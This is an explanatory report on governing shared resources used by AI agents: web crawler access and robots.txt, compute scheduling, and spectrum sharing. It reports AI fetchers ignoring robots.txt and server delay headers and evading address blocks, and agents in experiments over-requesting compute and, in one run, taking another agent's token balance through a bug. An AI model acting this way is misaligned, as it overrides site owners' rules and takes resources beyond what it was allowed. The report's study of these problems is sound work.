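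Monthly visits from search engines to the average English article fell from 4,222 before May 2024 to 3,559 afterwards, a drop of 15.7 per cent. Visits to the German versions fell by 10.8 per cent. English articles therefore kept 84.3 per cent of their search visits and German ones 89.2 per cent, a relative loss of about 5.5 per cent for the English articles. Compared with the French versions, the relative loss was 4.8 per cent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

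So most of the fall in English visits was matched in languages whose readers mostly did not get the summaries by default. The summaries caused the remaining 5 per cent only if English and German visits would otherwise have moved together, as they did in the five months before the change. That figure probably understates the effect on people who saw a summary, because only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. Google disputes the measure of referrals, as Southern noted in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026).

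There is less evidence about contributors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan review research showing that people asked fewer questions on the programming site Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release. On Wikipedia, popular recent articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles, but there was weaker evidence that people edited them less. Comments on Reddit rose with exposure to Google's summaries, perhaps because the summaries often link to Reddit. AI can therefore reduce contributions, but a site that AI services cite prominently may benefit. Wikimedia presented a strategy against the risk of reduced contributions at its 2026 conference, which Claessens described in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* (2026).

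### robots.txt

The web's basic access rule is a file called robots.txt. Each entry names a crawler and the paths it should or should not fetch. This example asks GPTBot, the crawler that gathers training data for OpenAI, to stay away entirely, and asks all others to wait 30 seconds between pages:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
Crawl-delay: 30
```

The IETF made the format a standard in 2022 but left out the delay line, which is an informal addition. In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, these entries are norms because they have no "or else", meaning a stated penalty for violations.

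Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance on a busy university website. They started with a permissive robots.txt file, then introduced three stricter versions for two weeks each. The first specified a 30-second delay, the second limited most bots to one section of the site, and the third banned most bots entirely. The table gives the share of requests that complied. Under the ban, only requests for robots.txt itself counted as compliant.

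| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100.0% |
| AI data scrapers | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| Crawlers for search-optimisation firms | 64.5% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
| Browsers run by scripts, without a screen | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| Average of all types | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

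Compliance fell as the rules became stricter, which is when site owners need it most. But the averages somewhat exaggerate the problem because they count requests, and bots that ignore a ban make many more requests than bots that obey it. Many bots also waited 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to.

Compliance varied widely by company. Under the full ban, every request from GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot complied, compared with 4.3 per cent of those from Apple's crawler, although Apple had promised to respect robots.txt. Some of the apparent violations may have come from other programs using a well-known crawler's name, since a bot can identify itself by any name.

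A company can also change which of its programs follow robots.txt. The table's figures for AI assistants are for ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. OpenAI now says robots.txt may not apply to this program because a person initiates each fetch. Chen and colleagues tested such fetchers between September and November 2026 by asking AI services questions about pages on two websites they had set up. Each page had a unique code, so they could match every answer to a request in their logs. Anthropic's fetcher read robots.txt before nearly all its page requests, but ChatGPT-User never did.

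They also found no sign that xAI's fetcher read robots.txt. This result is less certain because the fetcher presents itself as an ordinary browser, so a request for the file would have been hard to trace to it. Both test sites allowed all crawlers, so the experiment shows which fetchers checked for rules but can't show how they would have treated a ban.

OpenAI's argument has some merit, because a browser doesn't check robots.txt when a person clicks a link. But the browser requests one copy of the page, while xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests per question. None of the services tested waited when a server sent the standard Retry-After header with a ten-second delay, even though the header is meant to protect the server regardless of who prompted the request.

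### Blocking addresses and demanding computation

A server can refuse all requests from a particular internet address. This works against a crawler that keeps the same address, but operators can rent new addresses or route traffic through other people's networks. xAI's requests came from more than a thousand networks. When Chen and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand, only 38 belonged to hosting companies, so a block on data centres would have missed most of the traffic. Blocking the other networks as well would risk shutting out their ordinary customers.

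A site can also make each visitor solve a puzzle. CAPTCHAs are meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, but they are becoming less useful because AI can solve them. A proof-of-work gate gives the puzzle to the visitor's computer instead. The site sends a random string, and the browser tries one number after another until the hash of the string and number together (a fixed-length value computed from them) starts with *d* zero bits. This takes 2<sup>*d*</sup> tries on average, but the site can check the answer by computing a single hash.

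The required computation is small for a reader and larger for a crawler, but often not large enough to deter it. If each page takes one second of processor time, ten million pages take about 2,800 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $110 at four cents an hour. A well-funded company can easily pay that, while a reader with an old phone may wait much longer than a second for a page.

In practice, these gates may work mainly because they require visitors to run JavaScript, the language of programs inside web pages. Chen and colleagues found no sign that the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI ran it, so the gates would probably block them and keep the page from the people whose questions they were trying to answer. Any of these companies could meet the requirement by running a full browser.

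### Signed identity and stated preferences

A program can claim any name, so a more reliable check needs cryptography. Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group adopted as a draft standard in September 2026, lets an operator sign its requests:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a known address on its own website.
2. Its agent uses the private key to sign each request, including the destination and an expiry time.
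3. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the request came from somebody who holds the operator's key.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this kind of signature a passport for agents. It works from any internet address, so an honest operator no longer suffers for the bad behaviour of others on its network. But the signature does not show what the agent will do with a page or whether it has a user's permission. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that a simple script can use a valid agent identity, so the signature does not prove that a language model is involved.

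Signing with Web Bot Auth is also voluntary. Some developers would rather not announce their agents, and it is unclear whether the law requires them to. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a retailer's case against a shopping agent that worked inside customers' accounts without identifying itself as AI. In August 2026, a US federal appeals court vacated the preliminary injunction the retailer had won.

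Another IETF group, AI Preferences (AIPREF), is developing a vocabulary for sites to state which uses of their content they allow. In robots.txt, a site can allow or refuse a named crawler but cannot distinguish between uses. This matters most with Google, which uses the same crawler for its search engine and its AI products. A site that blocks the crawler to keep its text out of AI also disappears from the search engine that supplies about 88 per cent of referrals. AIPREF's vocabulary would let the site permit search and refuse training, either in robots.txt or in a header sent with each page. The group's charter excludes enforcement, however, so Google or any other company could still ignore the preference.

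### Payment and bulk access

Cloudflare began testing Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. A site owner chooses whether to allow, block or charge each AI crawler that Cloudflare can identify. A crawler that must pay receives the HTTP status code 402 ("Payment Required") and a price, and Cloudflare handles the payment. Only sites that route their traffic through Cloudflare can use the system.

Charging per fetch also doesn't pay publishers for much of a page's value. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each used a page fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question. If a fetch costs one cent and the company uses the copy in a thousand answers, the publisher still receives one cent. That is a reasonable price for serving the page once, but it pays its writers little. The companies also largely ignored the headers that limit how long a copy may be reused. On pages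 that set such a limit, 76 per cent of Anthropic's answers used a copy older than the site allowed.

In July 2026 Cloudflare announced Pay Per Use, an experiment that pays a publisher when its content appears in an answer. This comes closer to paying for the text itself, but the publisher can't see the answers and needs someone else to count them. Chowdhury proposes an open alternative in which a site publishes prices and conditions for each purpose, checks signed requests itself and issues a signed receipt for every page. In his prototype, the checks took less than a millisecond per request. He acknowledges that a receipt proves only that the page was delivered, not what the buyer did with it.

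Large sites can negotiate directly, as Reddit did when it agreed to share data with Google, but small sites have little to bargain with. A site can also offer all its content as one download. Wikipedia does this, and the programmer Willison argues that there is no excuse for crawling it. Companies crawl it anyway, probably because a company that already crawls the whole web would have to write special code for each download. Bulk files also do little to help an agent that needs the current version of one page.

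### One operator behind many names

The Sybil problem undermines any per-visitor limit. Suppose a site lets each visitor make *q* free requests a day, each request is worth *v* to a crawler's operator, and a new identity costs *c* a day to maintain. An operator with *k* identities gets *kq* requests a day, and each added identity pays for itself if *qv* is greater than *c*. If *q* is 1,000 and a request is worth a tenth of a cent, the limit holds only if an identity costs at least a dollar a day. An internet address can cost much less than that, and an invented browser name costs nothing.

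Signatures alone don't stop one operator from using many identities. An operator can register a hundred domain names, publish a key on each and sign every request correctly, and nothing in the signatures will show that one company controls all the keys. To discourage this, someone has to vet identities or limit newcomers' access until they build a record. Cloudflare keeps a list of verified bots and can remove those that misuse content. The list works because operators don't want to lose their place on it, but it also gives Cloudflare the power to decide which crawlers many sites will trust.

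The opposite error is to treat many people as one. If a million people use the same company's assistant, a per-operator limit gives them no more access in total than one small crawler. Komaitis and Rumman Chowdhury (2026) argue in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* that sites need to know whom an agent is acting for and what that person authorised. In the terms.txt design, a user's identity provider can issue a token showing that the agent has a real subscriber behind it, without revealing who. The site also has to trust the provider, because one that issued tokens to invented people would bring back the Sybil problem.

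The rest of a commons institution depends on this boundary. A monitor who can't connect requests to an operator can't measure how much that operator takes. If offenders can return under a new name, no penalty can hurt them much more than having to get one. During the Wikidata outage, the first rate limits failed because engineers did not yet know which traffic to limit.

### Who loses when sites close

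Blocking automated access to websites can harm people who never overloaded a server. A study of 14,000 web domains by Longpre and colleagues, which Chowdhury summarises, found that restrictions on AI crawlers barely existed in April 2023. A year later they covered more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained domains in three training datasets. Because robots.txt cannot distinguish between purposes, sites that meant to refuse commercial training also shut out archives and researchers. In January 2026, after scrapers took the Wikidata service down, an emergency block also shut out a user whose program made two requests an hour.

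Prices could also favour large companies. At the terms.txt proposal's example price of $0.002 per page for training, 100 million pages would cost $200,000. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but many university groups could not. Companies that crawled pages before sites restricted access also already have their copies. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that identity checks could also create unequal access, with a two-tiered web that admits known agents and blocks anonymous ones. People who browse through an agent, including some who cannot easily use a screen, could lose access to pages they could have opened themselves.

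Those who favour boundaries reply that an unprotected site is not open to everyone either. Researchers and librarians were among the users who could not rely on the Wikidata service in May 2026. A clear boundary can also admit outsiders. A site can publish free terms for archives and research, charge for training, and let a signed agent use its owner's subscription. That answers much of the objection for honest users, but a commercial crawler may claim to be an archive. The site can detect this only later, from what the crawler's operator does with the text, and then withdraw the crawler's access.

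This reply is weaker where one company sets the terms. Since September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and agents from pages with advertising on newly added domains, and it treats a crawler with several purposes according to the most restricted one. Site owners can change the setting. Readers who use agents and the developers of small crawlers have no vote on the default, although under Ostrom's third principle most of those affected would help make the rule.

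## How compute and inference capacity are shared among agents

Keeping outsiders off a computing cluster is easier than keeping them off a public website, because the cluster's owner can refuse them accounts. Dividing the cluster among the agents that have accounts is harder. They compete for processor time, memory and inference capacity, which is a provider's ability to run a trained model and return its answers. Providers usually measure inference in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

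### When compute is a commons

Inference sold by the token is a private good, like a rented processor, as long as the provider can serve every paying customer. Compute becomes a common-pool resource when several agents draw on one limited supply and nobody can easily stop any of them from taking more. Examples are a university cluster open to all staff, a token budget that a company has bought for all its agents, and a provider's account-wide rate limit, where one agent's burst of requests locks out the others. Machines can be a common-pool resource among members even when outsiders are excluded.

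In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom listed mainframe computers as commons, alongside fishing grounds and irrigation canals. She separated the resource system, such as the computer, from the resource units that users take from it, such as processing time. A pooled token budget is much like a company treasury, which she added in *Reformulating the Commons*, with budget allocations as its units.

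A cluster supplies a flow of processor-hours. Heavy use today doesn't reduce the number available tomorrow, so overuse causes queues and slow responses but usually no lasting damage. A prepaid token budget is a stock, which agents can exhaust. With regular top-ups, it lasts as long as agents withdraw no more, on average, than the top-ups add. Fish left in the sea breed, and unspent tokens remain available, but an unused processor-hour is lost, so the restraint that preserves a fishery can waste a cluster's capacity.

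Who can set limits depends on who governs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations. An organisation that runs every agent can impose any quota. Organisations that share a platform have to agree on the rules. The open internet has no central authority, and any governance has to come from many separate bodies.

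### Quotas and fair-share scheduling

The simplest rule gives each of *n* agents a quota of *C*/*n*, where *C* is the capacity. A fixed quota wastes whatever its holder doesn't use, so max-min fairness gives the unused capacity to agents that request more. If one of three agents requests only 20 per cent of a processor, the other two get 40 per cent each instead of 33. To reward contributions, a scheduler can give agent *i* a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> and a share of *w*<sub>i</sub>/Σ*w*<sub>j</sub>. *Per-Server Dominant-Share Fairness (PS-DSF)* (2016) uses this weighted share as its baseline. With such weights, an operator who supplied two-thirds of the hardware could have two-thirds of the capacity.

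Under max-min fairness, no user gains by asking for more of a single resource than it needs. Users can game cruder rules, and *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a 2011 set of slides by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gives two real cases. One cloud provider had separate quotas for two kinds of task, map and reduce. Users who found the map quota too low ran their map tasks in the slots meant for reduce tasks. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80 per cent of the time, and some users ran empty loops to qualify.

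Fair-share scheduling has no fixed quota. It moves heavy past users down the queue. Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on many supercomputers, computes a factor

*F* = 2<sup>−*U*/*S*</sup>

where *S* is the fraction of the cluster promised to an account and *U* is the fraction it has recently used. An account that has used exactly its share has a factor of 0.5, and one that has used twice its share has 0.25. By default, according to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, Slurm combines this factor with others, such as a job's age and size, to decide which job runs next. A heavy user can still run jobs on an idle machine, so the rule wastes less than a fixed quota.

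Arizona State University lets its staff, students and collaborators use its supercomputer for free, and lowers the priority of those who have recently used it heavily. The university's *Slurm Fairshare Score* gives the formula for the priority score as *F* = 2<sup>−usage/10,000</sup>, with usage in core-hours (one processor core running for one hour). The system halves the weight of past usage every week. A new user who uses 20,000 core-hours today drops from 1 to 0.25 and, if they run nothing more, recovers to 0.5 in a week and 0.71 in two. Somebody who steadily uses 10,000 core-hours a week settles at about 0.37.

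The Sybil problem weakens this rule. An operator that spreads 20,000 core-hours over four new accounts has a factor of 0.71 on each, instead of 0.25 on a single account. Slurm can arrange accounts in a tree, so a cluster that can identify operators could give each operator one share to divide among all its agents.

### Sharing processors and memory together

Quotas are harder to set when agents need different mixtures of resources. In *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011), Ghodsi and colleagues proposed comparing agents by their dominant resource, meaning the resource each agent takes the largest fraction of. The scheduler then equalises those fractions.

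Their standard example is a cluster with 9 CPUs (processors) and 18 GB of memory. Each of agent A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of agent B's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, which is 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors. If A runs *x* tasks and B runs *y*, equal dominant shares require

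2*x*/9 = *y*/3, so *y* = 2*x*/3.

The CPUs run out first. Their limit is *x* + 3*y* ≤ 9, which becomes 3*x* ≤ 9, so *x* = 3 and *y* = 2. A receives 3 CPUs and 12 GB, B receives 6 CPUs and 2 GB, and each has two-thirds of its dominant resource. The remaining 4 GB stay idle because no CPUs are left to use with them.

If the two agents had split the cluster in half, A could have run only 2.25 tasks and B only 1.5, so both gain from sharing it. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2026) defines this property, called sharing incentive, as a guarantee that each of *n* agents gets a dominant share of at least 1/*n*. The guarantee also affects whether operators contribute machines, because an operator who would do better alone has no reason to add any to a pool. Ostrom argued that people have little motivation to maintain a resource without a fair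 and orderly way of dividing it.

Dominant resource fairness is also strategy-proof, meaning that no agent can get more work done by misstating its needs. Suppose agent B claims that each task needs 2 GB of memory instead of 1. It still runs two tasks, but it now holds 4 GB and uses only half, so the false claim ties up capacity without helping B. Metin (2025), in *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness*, found a strategy by which users who inflate their demands receive more resources, and proposed a faster method that favours small requests.

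### Letting prices do the work

A congestion price rises when demand exceeds capacity and falls when capacity is idle. If *D* is demand, one simple rule for the next period's price is

*p*<sub>next</sub> = max(0, *p* + α(*D* − *C*))

where α sets how fast the price moves. Agents with urgent work pay, and the rest wait for a quieter hour. The scheduler doesn't need to know which jobs are urgent, but it does need agents whose operators care about the bill.

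With several resources, somebody has to find the right price for each. One solution is to give every agent an equal share of each resource and let them trade in a competitive market. In the example with 9 CPUs and 18 GB, A would then run about 4.1 tasks and B about 1.6, using all the CPUs and memory. But Ghodsi and colleagues showed that an agent can gain by lying in this market. If B overstates its memory needs as before, it runs 1.8 tasks and A runs only 3.6.

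Ostrom's second design principle has two parts, so the rules can be judged on each.

| Rule | Fit with local conditions | Match with contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | Poor: the limit is the same at midnight and at the busiest hour | Only if everyone contributes equally |
| Fair-share scheduling | Fair: heavy users wait only when there is a queue | Good if *S* follows contributions; ASU's free access ignores them |
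| Dominant resource fairness | Good for different mixtures of needs, but blind to urgency | Equal unless the scheduler adds weights |
| Congestion prices | Good: the price follows the load | Users pay for what they take, but past contributions earn nothing |

Peruvian irrigators guarantee every household a minimum amount of water in a drought, and prices do worst by that standard. A cluster could provide a similar guarantee by giving each agent a small free allowance and charging for the rest. Under the other three rules, people have to set the weights. A group must decide whether supplying hardware counts for more than supplying useful results, and its members could vote on such criteria.

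### Agents left to themselves

Without an allocation rule, language-model agents often ask for too much. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents share a simulated server with 20 TFLOPS (trillion operations a second) to give out in each round. The agents produced images, text, video, code and speech, and their scores rose with the compute they received. In each of five rounds, every agent requested between 2 and 8 TFLOPS. If the requests added up to *X* and *X* was more than 20, an agent that had asked for *x* received only

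*x*(20/*X*)<sup>2</sup>.

The server then delivered 400/*X* in total, so every extra request shrank the supply. If all five agents ask for 4, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 while the others stay at 4, it gets 5.6 and they get 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets 2. The penalty for overuse is steeper than in Hardin's pasture, but the incentive is the same. An agent that cares only about its own compute should always ask for 8, because within these limits a larger request gets it more, whatever the others do.

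Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. The first told agents to put their own task first, the second to put avoiding overload first, and the third stated both goals without ranking them. The second and third reduced overload, but none of the three ended it, although the agents saw a report of the allocations and cuts after every round. Some agents kept their requests high and relied on others to cut back. The experiment was small, with three repetitions of each condition.

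A quota of 4 TFLOPS per agent would have ended this race, and so would a high enough price. When requests total exactly 20 TFLOPS, an agent that asks for one more gains about 0.5, while the other four lose about 1.5 between them. A charge that covers their loss therefore removes the incentive to ask for more.

Equal treatment does not always work so well. Huang and colleagues also had three agents queue for one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. Each job had a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage, and only the first 20 hours were cheap. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials the first agent moved the third to the front, and it never moved the second. When moving another agent was free, the first and third agents tended to form an alliance, use the cheap hours and finish both stages, which left the second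 agent's job undone. An $80 fee for each move made the alliance short-lived.

Huang and colleagues count the alliance as a failure, and it was one for the second agent. But taking turns would have completed even less, leaving all three jobs unfinished. The three first stages would have used 18 of the 20 cheap hours. The remaining two hours would have been too few for any second stage, and no agent could have afforded one at the later price.

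In September 2026, the blogger snats tested a shared stock of tokens instead of a flow. *The agents, they just want to talk* describes how five GPT-5.6 agents were told to live as long as possible and given no other task. Everything they wrote used up tokens. In one run, each agent started with 5,000 tokens, and there was also a common pool of 2,000, which gained 1,000 after the first minute and every five minutes after that. The agents knew that more tokens would come but not when. The first agent to realise that it could draw on the pool raced to claim the tokens, but the agents later left one another notes and began to cooperate.

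In another run, each agent started with 2,000 tokens, the pool held 2,000, and the agents had to sign their messages in a shared file. One agent again took the pool. The agents then discovered that the command for withdrawing tokens also worked on other agents' balances, and one agent took 1,750 tokens from another. The blogger had allowed this through a coding mistake and decided not to fix it.

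A few informal runs with one model can't show how common such behaviour is, and the prompt strongly encouraged it. Ostrom noted that people who are unsure of surviving the year give little weight to later returns, and these agents were in a similar position. Simulations such as GovSim test more systematically whether agents conserve a stock that regrows. The coding mistake still shows that private shares offer no protection if the software lets anyone withdraw them.

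### Capacity games

In a capacity game, *N* agents decide independently in each round whether to use a resource that can serve *C* of them. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran 43 experiments with three or four agents. The agents knew *N* and *C* and saw recent attendance. An agent scored a point if it requested access when there was room or stayed away when there was not, and lost a point otherwise.

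The benchmark was an agent that requests access at random with probability *C*/*N*. With four agents (*N*) and two places (*C*), that probability is one half. The resource overloads when three or four agents request access at once, which happens in 5 of 16 equally likely cases, or 31.25 per cent of rounds. Small language models overloaded it in 53.8 per cent of rounds and large ones in 72.5 per cent.

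The comparison by size is weak evidence that more capable models do worse. The large models included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind current ones, and Mori and Johnson acknowledge that personality prompts and added randomness also varied between runs. Those prompts could matter a great deal, since with three large-model agents and one place, overload ranged from 25 per cent of rounds when all three were prompted to be cautious to 89 per cent when they were prompted to be optimistic.

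About a quarter of the 154 agents were cautious and rarely made requests. Their longest spells without access averaged 73.5 rounds, and three of them got no access in 100 rounds. An alarm that reports only overloads would miss such agents. Random choice also wastes capacity. If four agents each choose at random whether to request one of two places, at least one place stays empty in another 5 of 16 rounds on average.

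Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents built on GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models with 124 million to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Johnson chose them to represent models that run inside cheap devices. Each model predicted the next number in a list of recent attendance figures, without reasoning about the game, and separate code turned the prediction into a probability of requesting access.

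When capacity was below about half the number of agents, random choice with probability *C*/*N*, the ratio of capacity to agents, caused the least overload. When capacity was higher, a mixture of different models with a simple learning rule brought overload close to zero. The result suggests that designers should check this ratio before adding complexity. It is weak evidence about today's leading models, because "intelligence" in the paper's title mostly means variety among small models and a learning rule outside them.

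The scoring can also mislead. With one place for seven agents, the resource overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet one group of agents "won" 84.2 per cent of the time. Seeking access could succeed in at most 8.5 per cent of rounds, so most of those wins must have come from staying away, which scored points without giving the agents access to the resource.

### Why identical agents crowd one server

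In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested newer models on a problem in which capacity went to waste. Sixteen agents each had one job and four rounds to complete it. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. B could process two jobs a round. A was down for the first two rounds and could then process six a round. If a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which ones it accepted. The agents' status report was two rounds out of date, so it showed A as down even after A had recovered.

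The agents first had to discover that server A had recovered. With one version of the report, agents running GPT-6 Luna missed 60.9 per cent of deadlines. Adding a 69-word explanation that A might recover cut this to 6.8 per cent, while a reminder of rules they already had cut it only to 51.6 per cent. The report's layout also affected whether agents tried A. In a controlled test that included the explanation, only 1.4 per cent of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried it when given a compact report, compared with 99.3 per cent when given a longer report with the same capacities and a separate timestamp for each server.

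Ezaki and colleagues then examined how agents respond to good news. They fixed the earlier events so that nine jobs remained in the last round, and told all nine agents that A had just served a request. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of completed jobs is

*C*(*m*, *b*) = min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

Sending seven requests to server A and two to the smaller server B completes eight jobs, the maximum. Sending all nine to A completes six and leaves B idle. After hearing the news, agents running Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A, and their groups completed about six jobs on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents made the opposite mistake, sending 147 of 216 requests to B and completing 4.88 jobs per group.

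The agents ran on the same model and received the same prompt, so each had the same probability of choosing A. When that probability was close to one, they all chose A without copying one another, since none could see the others' choices. An agent that knew this would choose B, where it was certain to succeed, over A, where its chance was 6 in 9. But if all nine reasoned this way, they would all choose B and complete only two jobs.

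Identical agents that choose independently do best by randomising. If each picks A with probability 0.74, the group completes 7.40 jobs on average, because the number choosing A is usually close to six or seven. None of the five models reached this average after receiving the news. Telling agents that nine jobs were waiting did not solve the problem either, and Haiku agents still chose A every time.

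Giving agents different inputs helped. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt without explaining its purpose. To check that the benefit came from the numbers being different, and not just from their presence, they used the same set of numbers in two ways. In one, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in the other, each agent received a different one. The table gives the average number of completed jobs.

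| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol agents sent almost the same share of requests to server A whether the numbers within a group matched (160 of 216) or differed (158 of 216). Only the distribution among groups changed. In an earlier test, Sol agents never chose server B when their number was below 0.7, but usually did when it was higher. Agents that follow this pattern tend to choose the same server as the rest of their group when their numbers match, and to split between the servers when their numbers differ.

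Haiku agents ignored the numbers until they had a rule for using them. When the prompt assigned agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and all others to A, Haiku and Sol agents followed the rule exactly and averaged 7.46 completed jobs. Under an incomplete rule that assigned only agents with low numbers to B and let the others choose, Luna's average fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because too many of the others also chose B.

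Crowding does not always cost anything. With *n* jobs, capacities *a* and *b*, and *h* rounds left, sending everything to A loses

min{*n*, *h*(*a* + *b*)} − min{*n*, *ha*}

jobs that the group could have completed. With nine jobs and one round, this is 8 − 6 = 2. With six jobs, or with a second round, it is zero. Haiku agents matched these predictions exactly. A cluster with spare capacity or patient users can therefore tolerate identical agents, while one with tight deadlines cannot.

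These were simulations with two servers, and each agent had instructions to finish only its own job. The models' choices were also unstable. Without the news, the share of Luna agents that chose A ranged from 27 to 52 per cent between batches with identical prompts. A designer who relies on unexplained numbers to spread the load would have to test again whenever the model changes.

A commons of agents can therefore fail when its members leave capacity unused, as well as when they take too much. Quotas do not fix underuse. Each agent in the last round made a single request, which any workable quota would allow. A's existing limit of six turned away three requests but did not send them to B. Lowering everyone's quota would only have left more servers idle.

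The remedy is a rule about who goes where. Ostrom described such a rule in a human commons at Alanya in Turkey, where fishers draw lots for fishing spots and then move along one spot each day. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI that can see every waiting job, and propose comparing it with a simple scheduler that has the same information. A single organisation could install either one. Agents from different operators could get the same result if their operators agreed to follow a shared registry that numbers the waiting jobs from 1 to 9, then sends the first seven to A and the other two to B.

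## How rival radios monitor and share spectrum

Radios that share a band of frequencies need to spread out across it, as agents do when they choose between servers. Crowding harms radios more, because an overloaded server still completes some jobs, while two radios that transmit on the same frequency at once can destroy both messages. Between 2016 and 2019, teams in a US government contest built rival radio networks that avoided such collisions partly by exchanging transmission plans. A commercial US service, the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, relies instead on databases that assign frequencies and sensors that detect naval radar.

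### Spectrum as a commons

A receiver picks up every signal on its frequency. If an unwanted signal is about as strong as the wanted one, the receiver usually can't separate them. When Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues put two transmitters on one channel in *SC2 CIL*, more than 99 per cent of the packets could not be decoded. Spectrum is therefore highly subtractable. It is also hard to exclude anyone who has a transmitter. Like processor time, airtime is lost if nobody uses it, but overuse does no lasting damage.

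How much one radio interferes with another depends on where they are. Transmitters far enough apart can use the same frequency without trouble. Interference can also be one-sided, for instance when an obstacle shields one network but not the other. *DARPA SC2 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2018), a set of seminar slides on the contest, points out that simple reactions to interference can work badly in such cases. A transmitter may be ruining a neighbour's reception without suffering any interference itself, so the neighbour has to report the problem to it.

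Regulators have mostly used two arrangements. An exclusive licence reserves a band for one holder, often the winner of an auction. In July, the US communications regulator adopted rules for auctioning 160 MHz of the upper C-band (FCC, 2026). Licences prevent interference but waste airtime, since the holder rarely uses the whole band all the time. In an open band, such as those used by Wi-Fi, anyone with approved equipment may transmit, but nobody can count on good service. Regulators are still choosing between the two. *Spectrum supercycle* (Blackman, 2026) describes the British regulator's attempt to balance mobile networks and Wi-Fi in the upper 6 GHz band.

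Dynamic sharing is a third arrangement, in which radios or databases reassign frequencies as demand changes.

### Radios that announce their plans

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge to find out whether independently built radios could share spectrum without a central controller. Each team designed its own network and kept its methods private. The matches took place in Colosseum, an emulator with 128 software-defined radios, which use programs to produce most of their signals. Cables connected the radios to a machine that reproduced how their signals would fade and mix in a real landscape.

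Each match had five teams of ten radios. Every radio received streams of data to deliver, such as voice calls, video and files, each with a required speed and a deadline. A team earned points for a stream only after meeting its requirements for several seconds in a row, so a short burst of interference could stop the team from scoring on that stream for much longer than the burst lasted.

The networks had too little in common to exchange messages over the air, so one radio in each served as a gateway to a separate wired network. The gateways exchanged messages there in a common format called the Collaborative Intelligent Radio Network (CIRN) Interaction Language, or CIL. Teams had to announce which frequencies they planned to use and when, and could add the location and power of each transmitter. They also reported estimates of their own scores.

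The final report of the third-placed team, Zylinium, shows how a network used these messages. Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020) describes four steps:

1. Each radio measures the signal strength on every channel and sends the results to its gateway.
2. The gateway combines these measurements with the other teams' announcements, giving more weight to transmitters that are close by.
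3. It sends its own radios a short list of the least occupied channels.
4. Each radio picks from the list whenever its turn to transmit comes.

In an earlier version, each radio chose independently from the whole band. This scattered the network's transmissions over almost every channel, so rivals could not find a steady gap even when more than half the band was free.

In the second year of the contest, Zylinium tested its software with and without the part that used the announcements, and the teams' collective score was much higher with it. But DARPA provided no way to turn off the language, so nobody could compare whole matches with and without it. Stojadinovic and colleagues later built a simpler test with 32 channels and between 8 and 40 pairs of radios, each pair choosing a channel at random every second. Without announcements, pairs on the same channel all failed. With them, a pair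 that saw *N* others on its channel transmitted with probability 1/(*N* + 1). Two pairs on one channel would each transmit half the time, so exactly one got through in half of such cases. Announcements raised throughput by about 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum with 8 pairs, and by more than 12 per cent with 40. The gains would probably be larger if pairs could move to an empty channel instead of only backing off.

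### Protecting established users

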